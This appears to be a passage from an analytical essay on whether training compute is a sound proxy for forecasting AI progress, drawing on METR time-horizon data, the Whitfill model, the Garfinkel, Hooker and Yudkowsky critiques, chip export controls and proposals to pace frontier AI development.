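The exponent depends on how researchers fit the curve. OpenAI's 0.05 comes from a formula with no term for irreducible error, so it describes how the total loss falls. Forethought notes that the later Chinchilla results bend away from a straight line on a logarithmic graph, and interprets this as even worse scaling. But irreducible error would produce the same bend even if the reducible part of the loss kept falling at a constant rate.

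Advice based on these laws has changed too. The OpenAI team expected the best amount of data to grow as C^0.27, so ten times as much compute would call for 1.9 times as much data, compared with 3.2 times under Chinchilla's square-root rule. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a survey which found that published scaling laws are hard to reproduce and that estimates from small models are unreliable. The finding that models improve smoothly with scale is much better established than any particular exponent.

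### From error to ability

The goal of building a transformative model is capability, not a lower loss on text. According to Forethought, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, that much extra compute cuts the loss by only 19%, yet each new model was obviously more capable.

A simple model shows how loosely loss is connected to the length of tasks an AI system can complete. Suppose the system fails at each step of a task with probability e, and one failure ruins the task. It then has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69/e steps. If e fell at the same rate as the loss, ten times as much compute would allow tasks only 12% longer. But METR's time horizons have grown about fivefold or more in the time it takes training compute to rise tenfold. Either failures fall much faster than the loss or models have learned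 to detect and correct their mistakes, and the scaling law predicts neither.

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two versions of the scaling hypothesis. In the weak version, error falls as a power law in compute, a claim that experiments can refute. In the strong version, new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that nobody can refute this version because it does not predict which abilities will appear or when.

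Performance on individual tasks can also get worse with scale. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) notes such declines on some tasks, though even larger models reversed some of them. A compute-based forecast therefore needs direct evidence of how ability has changed with compute, averaged over many tasks.

### The record up to late 2026

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Epoch AI's index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score. Models score higher for doing well on harder tests. Like an IQ scale, the index's scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A rise from 130 to 150 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 15% more capable.

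METR's time horizon has a more natural unit. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives horizons at a 50% success rate of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019), about 2 hours for OpenAI's o3, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR initially estimated 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, but only about one hour at an 80% success rate. From 2 seconds to 12 hours is a 21,600-fold increase in seven years.

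Progress on both measures has sped up. The index figures in the table come from Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, and the figures for growth in time horizons come from *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 8 points a year before 2024 | About 15.5 points a year in May 2026 |
| METR time horizon | About threefold a year before 2024 | About tenfold a year in early 2026 |
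| Training compute of leading language models | About fivefold a year since 2020 | About fivefold a year |

At fivefold a year, training compute rises tenfold in about 17 months. For each tenfold rise, the index gained about 11 points at its earlier pace and about 22 at its recent pace. The growth rate of time horizons on a logarithmic scale also roughly doubled. Measured this way, returns to training compute have been increasing rather than steady.

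Training compute kept growing at the same rate, so it can't by itself explain the acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the acceleration to reinforcement learning, which took so little of the training budget at first that developers could expand it very quickly. On this view, growth should slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of compute spending and can only grow as fast as the budget. Longer reasoning before answering and AI's own contribution to research have also helped.

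The two measures are only partly independent, because both favor tasks with answers that a program can check, which are also the tasks developers can most easily train on. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR also acknowledged that even its expanded test set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Success on the tests can also overstate practical ability. According to the summary of METR's research, human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a standard programming benchmark.

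The evidence from late 2026 is harder for outsiders to check. When METR assessed Anthropic in November, it used Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, which included unreleased models. Globaia, a website that summarized the assessment, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's conclusion that progress was about twice as fast as before is partly a subjective judgment, but it is consistent with the public measures.

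### How much training compute explains

Forethought uses Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grew fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. Together, these increased effective compute about twelvefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied about 40% of that growth and training compute the rest.

The split between compute and algorithms is very uncertain because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If training compute grows fivefold a year, and algorithms improve 3.5-fold as Whitfill and colleagues estimated, compute explains 56% of the growth in effective compute. Over their 95% interval for algorithms, that share ranges from 31% to 71%. The split also treats compute and algorithms as separate causes, although much of the gain from the transformer appears only at large scale.

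So training compute alone explains about half of the gain, give or take 20 percentage points. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, last updated in November 2026, is consistent with this, as it attributes steady improvement to more compute, power and data together. As with staff in the earlier example, fitting a line to compute alone attributes the other inputs' effects to compute. That is acceptable when compute is used as a proxy, but it is a mistake in any argument about what compute would do by itself.

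### Garfinkel's objection

In 2018, when OpenAI reported that compute in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, many readers concluded that powerful AI was closer than they had thought. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, drew the opposite conclusion. People had already seen how much AI had improved. If compute had grown faster than they realized, each unit of progress had taken more compute than they thought, so they had been overestimating the returns to compute.

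In the five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings. At the pace of Moore's law, doubling every two years, it would have doubled only about two and a half times. Someone who assumed that slower pace would have overestimated the progress from each doubling by a factor of about seven. If compute growth fell back to the pace of Moore's law, progress would slow to about a seventh of its former rate.

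Garfinkel observed that people in other fields see rapidly growing inputs as bad news. Drug companies worry that their research spending keeps rising while the number of new drugs does not. He thought anyone who treated AI differently should explain why.

*On AI and Compute*, a reply posted on a forum in March 2019, frames the disagreement with an equation in which capability equals compute times the quality of algorithms. If compute is higher than people thought, either capability is higher too or algorithms are worse. Garfinkel in effect concluded that algorithms were worse, because he assumed that people could see how capable AI was. The reply concedes that this is probably the right default, but argues that capability is hard to observe and may have been higher than it looked.

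Its other, more useful answer is that if human-level AI requires some fixed amount of compute, faster growth brings the date closer regardless of how impressive current systems are. Garfinkel had anticipated this argument. He wrote that anyone making it must estimate the requirement from independent evidence, show that developers will reach it before growth stops, and show that having the compute would be nearly enough. He doubted that anyone could do all three convincingly. Cotra attempted to do so in her biological anchors report, published the following year.

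The objection therefore applies to people who extrapolate from past progress over time without considering how much compute it took. It has less force against a model fitted to accurate compute figures, because the model already accounts for the low returns. But it applies again if spending on experiments, data and staff grew faster than forecasters realize, because they would then be overestimating the returns to total investment in the way Garfinkel described.

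He was also right that the 3.4-month doubling could not last, but growth among leading language models slowed only to a doubling about every five months. He also expected people to be underwhelmed by how far AI had come when the slowdown arrived, which the record since 2019 does not support.

### Hooker's objection

In her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, because small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. She also found that a growing number of large models score below the best small model on a public leaderboard.

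She credits the gains to techniques that take little training compute, such as teaching models to follow instructions, having small models imitate large ones, and letting models reason in steps. She adds that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss in pre-training. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* quotes her as calling the results for practical tasks "murky or inconsistent". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports a related view from Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research would follow.

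Hooker compares models by parameter count, which is a poor measure of compute. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much training compute despite having 22 times as many parameters. BLOOM was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of the Chinchilla ratio, so it was far too large for its data. Some of the small models that did better in her comparisons were also trained using larger models, and their training compute doesn't include the compute used to train those larger models.

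A fivefold saving in the seven months between Falcon and Llama-3 is still large, since algorithms that improve threefold a year would account for a factor of only about 1.9. But a new small model beating an old large one shows that methods have improved, and forecasts based on effective compute already include such improvements. To show that scaling is dying, Hooker would need cases where developers used the same up-to-date methods with much more compute and gained little. *Frontier AI Regulation* predicted in 2023 that even if growth in scale slows, the most capable models will probably still be those that make good use of large amounts of compute.

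Defenders also have to explain why some developers stopped making their models bigger, and why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Hooker told Kahn that most companies would not quadruple the size of their models each year, "mainly because we're seeing saturation in the architecture". The AI publication Transformer instead suggests that companies lacked the chips to expand pre-training while also running experiments and serving users, and that for a year those other uses gave better returns. This explanation fits the continued growth in their compute budgets, which would be strange if they believed compute had stopped helping.

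Hooker has a commercial interest in her view, since her company, Adaption Labs, raised $50 million to build models that use less compute. The companies that buy the most chips have a much larger interest in the opposite view. Her own plans still depend on compute, and she told Kahn that compute used while a model answers gives "way more bang" than compute used for pre-training. If developers follow her advice, training FLOP will become a worse guide to capability, and forecasters will also have to count the compute that models use to answer.

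## What happens when compute and the other inputs stop moving together

A trend fitted to compute also captures the contributions of staff and data, so it can forecast well while all three grow together and still fail when something changes compute alone. Suppose a developer that quadruples its compute every year loses half its chips in a fire. Its compute falls to the level of six months earlier, but it still has the staff it hired and the methods it discovered since then, so its next model should be better than its compute alone would suggest.

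Predicting the effect of such a change requires a model of what compute does by itself. Whitfill and colleagues built one for METR's time horizon because they doubted that compute could keep growing at its past rate until 2030.

### From compute growth to longer tasks

In their model, Y is the time horizon at a 50% success rate, C is training compute and E is experiment compute, both in FLOP. A measures the quality of algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. The time horizon depends on effective compute alone:

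Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments:

change in A per year = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how strongly research responds to experiment compute, and β measures how much harder improvements become as algorithms get better. Growth economists use the same equation for research in general, usually with researchers as the input instead of compute.

The rest of the argument uses growth rates on a logarithmic scale. The first equation implies:

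growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run:

growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of E

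If experiment compute starts growing more slowly, algorithms keep improving at nearly the old pace for a while and then slow down to match. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of this adjustment takes only months when compute grows as fast as it has recently. They then assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, R, which gives their main result:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R

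Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this requires ε to have been constant, which means F is a power law. If F stays a power law, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues put ε at about 0.454 and λ/β at about 0.95. The exponent on research compute is then about 0.89, so ten times as much research compute eventually multiplies the time horizon by 7.7. Ten times as much training compute with no new algorithms multiplies it by only 2.8. Anyone who attributed the historical trend to larger training runs alone would therefore overstate the effect of a tenfold increase in training compute almost threefold.

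The steady growth rates alone cannot show that compute was the cause. Whitfill and colleagues get a causal result because they assume that experiment compute drives algorithms. They justify this assumption by saying that it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in compute but not in method. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and otherwise inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. If ε is constant, a graph of log time horizon against log training compute should show a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

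They fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those starting levels. The points flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models on the same text, which left the largest one short of data for its size. To correct for this, they replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss under the Chinchilla scaling law. The shared slope then explained 94.9% of the remaining variation.

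This is better evidence about cause than a historical trend, because compute changed by about four orders of magnitude while the methods stayed almost the same. But it covers only training compute. In the model, with λ/β at 0.95, nearly half of research compute's effect comes from experiments that improve algorithms, and comparing finished AI models cannot test that part. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider even the effect of training compute settled, because they had only two model families and some flattening remained after the correction.

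### The forecast for 2033

The forecast is based on OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, reconstructed from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years to 2030, it uses OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in the press, and assumes that FLOP per dollar will keep improving at the historical rate. On these figures, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past pace until 2028 and then slows.

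If the old trend continues, AI is projected to complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. If compute growth slows, the projected date is 2033. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the same milestone by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

The flattening in the Llama and Qwen results would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε fall as compute grew, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

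Their appendix adds human researchers to the compute-only model, giving them a weight of 0.67 in algorithmic research and experiment compute a weight of 0.33. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The two versions would differ more if compute stopped growing altogether while OpenAI's staff kept growing at its past rate. The compute-only model would predict no further progress, while the version with staff would still predict a rise of about 15% a year in the time horizon.

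Neither version includes AI systems that do research. The compute-only model explicitly rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without more chips. It does so by assuming that labor, human or artificial, never holds research back. Even in the appendix version, a one-time tenfold rise in research labor would eventually no more than roughly double the time horizon, a gain that took seven months at the old pace. Data has no term of its own either, so a shortage could appear only as a fall in ε.

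### What METR has measured since

Growth in OpenAI's compute was not expected to slow until 2028, so both the trend and the slowdown forecast implied that time horizons would keep doubling about every seven months in 2026. They doubled faster than that, and in January METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. Cotra, who now works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the older trend implied a time horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She had guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40.

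METR published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A month of full-time work is about four times as long, so reaching it would take two more doublings. At that pace, AI would reach the one-month milestone in mid-2027, about six years earlier than in the slowdown forecast and two years earlier than on the trend.

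The exact figures are uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November tests added longer tasks, but Cotra had pointed out that estimates of how long humans take on long tasks are often guesses. Still, a measured time horizon of 40 hours would have to be double the true value for progress to be back on the old trend.

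The relationship between time horizons and compute seems to have changed. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, OpenAI's time horizon and research compute had grown at nearly the same rate. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year, so research compute would also have had to grow about tenfold to keep pace. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity to grow only about fourfold in 2026. OpenAI could have moved chips from serving users to research, but if research already used half of them, moving all the rest would only have doubled its research compute.

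METR's investigation of Anthropic gives a possible explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks with internal data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain why progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled in pace. It tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind the 80% figure, among other evidence, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping its competitors.

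If METR is right, AI labor has increased greatly. Cotra does the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If training compute grows as before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute also grows as before, labor must increase by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. It must also keep increasing, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra guesses that labor has now increased about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report.

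Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. To make progress 2.5 times as fast, labor would have to rise 5.3-fold if compute stayed the same, but only 2.5-fold if both rose together. If this is right, AI explains less than 50% of the acceleration.

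Tadepalli's argument supports the proxy defense by giving a reason for research compute and AI labor to rise together. But it relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and the company's accounts do not show how much compute went to research. Under either explanation, training compute, which the older forecasts track, did not reflect the acceleration.

### Export controls and DeepSeek

In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, deliberately separating compute from the other inputs. Chinese developers still had capable researchers, and some had plenty of money. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of funding.

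DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the original US export controls, but the United States banned its sale to China in 2023. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta used more than ten times as much compute to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, yet V3 matched or beat it on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported.

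Compute was a poor measure of DeepSeek's effort. A forecaster who ranked developers by FLOP would have placed it far below Meta, because the restrictions had limited its chips more than its talent. DeepSeek's engineers also worked around the shortage by using fewer FLOP and moving less data between chips. The Lucas critique applies here because a ratio of compute to results measured at American companies would not have predicted this response.

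The DeepSeek case is weaker evidence on whether compute causes progress. DeepSeek could learn from methods and models that better-equipped developers had published, so its results do not show what the whole field could have done with a tenth of the chips. Chinese developers also remain behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models.

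Whitfill and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of how far a developer with less compute would lag. Suppose a developer always has a tenth of the leader's research compute, and time horizons double every seven months. If the developer has to discover its own algorithms, its time horizon is 7.7 times shorter than the leader's, which puts it about 21 months behind. If it can copy the leader's algorithms at once, the lag is about 11 months, due only to its smaller training runs.

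The second figure is within Amodei's range, but this result depends on how fast time horizons double. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the two lags shrink to about 11 and 5 months, and only the lag of the developer that discovers everything itself is within the range. The observed gap is consistent with compute having a large effect, but it is not enough to determine how much of that effect comes from experiments. It is also uncertain exactly how many chips Chinese developers have, because no one outside China knows.

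### Slower growth in chips

Compute growth may also slow for everyone. Epoch AI calculates that once Anthropic and OpenAI use most of the world's AI chips, fourfold annual growth in compute would require the world's spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

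Growth in compute is already slowing somewhat, judging by OpenAI's plans and AI chip sales. OpenAI expects its data center capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year in 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing much faster in 2023.

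Building times could add to the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues cite an Epoch AI essay by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho arguing that increasing lead times will slow the growth of compute. A company can rent existing servers quickly, but a larger expansion may need new buildings, power supplies and chip factories, which investors have to finance years before anyone can use them. So far, this has not slowed growth at the largest sites. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Installing chips after delivery has also become quicker. At the cloud company CoreWeave, it took about three months in early 2025 and weeks by the end of that year.

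If research compute slowed from fourfold to 2.5-fold growth a year, the compute-only model would predict that time horizons grow 34% more slowly. Accounting for staff, which would still grow 1.6-fold a year, the reduction would be 29%. That difference would matter little to a forecaster, but it could widen if AI agents do more of the research and developers get more work from each chip.

The reason for the slowdown also affects how well compute tracks total effort. If investors lose confidence, developers will have less money for chips, staff and data, and compute will remain a good index. If chips are scarce while money is plentiful, developers can hire more people or pay more for the same chips. If they pay more, spending on compute could keep rising while FLOP growth slows. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of using an AI chip had risen about 30% in 2026, and suspected Anthropic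 and OpenAI of causing most of the shortage.

A slowdown would not stop progress. Epoch AI points out that even constant spending would increase the stock of chips for years, that each generation of chips is better, and that companies can do research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed a large training run without stopping its other research. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

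The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of six weeks without the main training run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even doubling it would give a delay of less than a week.

The estimate is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and using existing models to help them. The large run can also use whatever they discover before it starts. As with GPT-5, the latest training run is a poor measure of the company's effort. But the small estimate is not evidence that compute has little effect on progress, because Anthropic postponed one use of compute and kept its chips.

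Other proposals would restrict research more directly. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to such research. The table compares the AI Futures Project's estimates.

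| Measure | What it restricts | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | One large training run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Labor from the newest AI | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Labor from the newest AI | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
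| 15% cap from January 2027 | Compute for capabilities research | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

The estimates for waiting periods assume that developers observe them throughout the period of rapid progress, so they are not directly comparable with estimates for a single delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found similar effects, with a 60-day wait delaying superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During a wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

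A waiting period is the reverse of an export control, because it restricts labor but not compute. Whitfill and colleagues' compute-only model would predict no delay from it. The AI Futures Project's model predicts a delay of weeks or months, because AI labor is one of its inputs. Someone who relied on compute alone could not compare the proposals that governments are now considering.

The compute-only model does much better on the 15% cap. In an example of how a company might divide its chips, Larsen and Dean give capabilities research 64%. Cutting that share to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3, which a company would need a little over 12 months to make up if its compute grew fourfold a year. This nearly matches the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year, although the 64% is only an illustration and the two models treat AI labor very differently. All of these delays are model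 predictions, and the AI Futures Project's model has recently underestimated how much AI speeds up research.

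## Which critiques the defense answers and which it does not

Forecasters can answer some critics by adding the missing input to their model, as Whitfill and colleagues did with staff, but according to the defense they often don't need to. If money buys the input, developers' spending on it tends to rise with their spending on chips, so a trend fitted to compute already includes its effect. This reply fails when money can't buy the input, or when the link between inputs and capability is about to change.

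A forecaster can safely leave data out if money can buy it, but otherwise a shortage of data won't show up in a company's budget. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), by Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to lead Open Philanthropy, defends Cotra's report against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the comments, one reader thought that a lack of datasets and training environments might hold AI back more than a lack of compute. Another answered that a company spending $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend a tenth as much on data, enough to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years. The first reader replied that data only seems easy to buy because the familiar examples are the ones that were easy to make.

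### A FLOP on one chip is not worth a FLOP on another

Shafiq and Biewer (2026) argue in *The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI* that FLOP are becoming a poor unit for comparing hardware. Published speeds are theoretical maximums, of which well-optimized work typically uses 35–50% and less optimized work may use only 10–20%. Nvidia has also raised the useful output of its systems without raising any chip's published speed, by giving the memory-heavy part of answering a question to one group of chips and the calculation-heavy part to another.

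Chip designs are also becoming more varied. The chip company FuriosaAI builds its processor around a more complex operation than the usual matrix multiplication, so each FLOP does more with the same data. Groq's chip has none of the separate high-bandwidth memory that analysts track, yet it moves data about 15 times as fast as Nvidia's B200. Whether operations run one after another or all at once also matters. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) points out that a machine that does a thousand operations in sequence can imitate one that does a thousand at once, but the reverse is not generally true.

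This critique applies to Premise 1, that forecasters can measure compute. Differences in how fully developers use their chips are a fairly small problem for that premise. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, raising utilization from 35% to 50% is equivalent to about three months of growth. Even raising it to 100% would be equivalent to only nine months, and the developer could make that gain only once.

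A growing gap between FLOP and useful work would be a more serious problem for the defense. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit calculations, a common kind in AI, grew only 2.6-fold. Counting those calculations understated the growth in capacity for agents by a factor of about 1.8. Two more years at the same rates would increase the error to a factor of more than five.

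Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by measuring compute in dollars, because buyers will pay more for a chip that does more useful work. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology, even though Nvidia's own business depends on a different design. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, note that policymakers already use both development cost and compute as proxies for capability. Cost is better than compute for tracking a developer's total effort.

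A forecast of spending is not enough to predict when a developer can afford a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP. That prediction also needs an estimate of how much useful computation a dollar will buy, and a new chip design could change that trend. Shafiq and Biewer propose modeling each type of chip separately, based on whatever currently limits it. But they expect ordinary graphics processors to remain dominant until 2028, so following the existing trend may not cause large errors before then. The defense therefore answers this critique for total investment, but for compute requirements only over the next few years.

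### Requirements may not carry over to the next paradigm

Cotra's estimate of the compute requirement assumes a version of the current AI paradigm, which is to train large neural networks by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce their errors. Yudkowsky objects that researchers look for different and easier approaches rather than simply following one as it gets cheaper, and a new approach may use compute in a different way. The first transformative system might not even have a network size or a number of training examples, which are two of the main quantities in Cotra's formula.

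Yudkowsky tested Cotra's assumptions by applying her rate of algorithmic progress to the past. He calculated that, at that rate, a network built with pre-transformer methods could have matched GPT-2 with only about twice as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design was about 77-fold even at 2017 levels of compute, which supports his doubts.

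Karnofsky replied that Cotra had estimated when developers could afford one particular route to transformative AI, without assuming that they would keep using the current approach. If someone finds a cheaper route first, transformative AI arrives sooner. He had made the same argument in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. On this reading, the forecast is a soft upper bound on the date. Cotra also warned in the report that the model probably gave too high a chance of transformative AI by about 2025, because a lack of datasets or safety testing could cause delays, and too low a chance by about 2075, because researchers would probably have found another path by then.

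Yudkowsky anticipated this reply in his essay, which he wrote as a dialogue with imaginary versions of the forecasters. He answered that the estimate is an upper bound only if the current approach would work at all, which he doubted. His imaginary opponents then accused him of inconsistency for denying that the estimate was an upper bound while also saying that it was predictably too high. He granted that they had a point, and explained that he thought the method provided very little information about when AI would arrive, but that he had other reasons to think Cotra's dates were too late.

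A bound also doesn't establish that growth in compute summarizes progress, which the defense needs. Suppose developers quadruple their compute every year and switch to a new method in year 2. At the scale of year 2, the new method is no better than the old one, but each tenfold increase in compute now improves a model as much as a thousandfold increase did before.

| Year | Compute used | Compute the old method would need for the same result |
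|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4.2 million |

If a transformative model would take a million units of compute with the old method, a forecaster extending the old trend would expect it at about the end of year 10. With the new method, the model arrives before the end of year 5. Effective compute depends on which method the forecaster uses as the baseline. After the switch, it grows 64-fold per year measured against the old method, but still only fourfold measured against the new one. Someone who tracked the second figure would see nothing unusual while capability grew much faster than before.

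The transformer was a much milder case. According to Gundlach and colleagues' figures, increasing a transformer's compute fourfold helped about as much as increasing an LSTM's compute 6.5-fold.

So far, forecasters have been able to count most new methods as ordinary algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky's example of a possible next step was mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, though he doubted it would succeed. It is now common, and DeepSeek used it for V3. He also warned that even a small shift would upset Cotra's calculation if it saved compute faster than she had assumed. Algorithmic progress did turn out to be much faster than she had assumed.

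To answer this critique, the defense would have to rely on premise 4, the record of steady returns to compute. That premise can't answer it, because the record is good evidence for the next few years of the current approach but doesn't show much about how a different approach would use compute.

### Some steps take calendar time

Davidson illustrates the problem of time in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* with the old joke that nine mothers can't make a baby in one month. Adding researchers leads to more duplicated work, and some tasks have to wait for the results of others. Chip production is hard to expand quickly because the supply chain is complex. Outside AI research, companies typically need decades to reorganize work around partial automation.

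Delays that chips can't shorten limit the benefit of more compute. Suppose a project takes a year, with six months spent on calculation and six on such delays. Ten times as many chips would reduce the total to 6.6 months, and an unlimited number would reduce it to six.

The defense can answer this critique only if premise 3 extends to time, so that compute can shorten delays as well as supply data and ideas. Sometimes it can, because a delay that seems fixed is mostly human labor that compute can replace. Shafiq and Biewer report that moving Nvidia's library of standard circuit designs to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months. According to the company's chief scientist, an AI tool now does it overnight on a single graphics processor. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, expects AI to cut the whole chip design process from about 18 months to weeks.

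But a finished chip design still needs a factory that can make it. Cerebras could make its wafer-sized chip only after the manufacturer TSMC developed a special process for it. Assembling high-end chips into finished packages has also been a persistent bottleneck. Faster design could even make manufacturing delays more important, because more designs would compete for the same production lines.

Trend forecasts have a partial defense that does not depend on premise 3. Past growth rates already reflect the time people spent hiring, building data centers and waiting for results. If those delays stay proportional to the rest of the process, extending the trend accounts for them. The method fails for forecasts in which progress speeds up sharply, because delays that were once a small part of the process then take up most of it.

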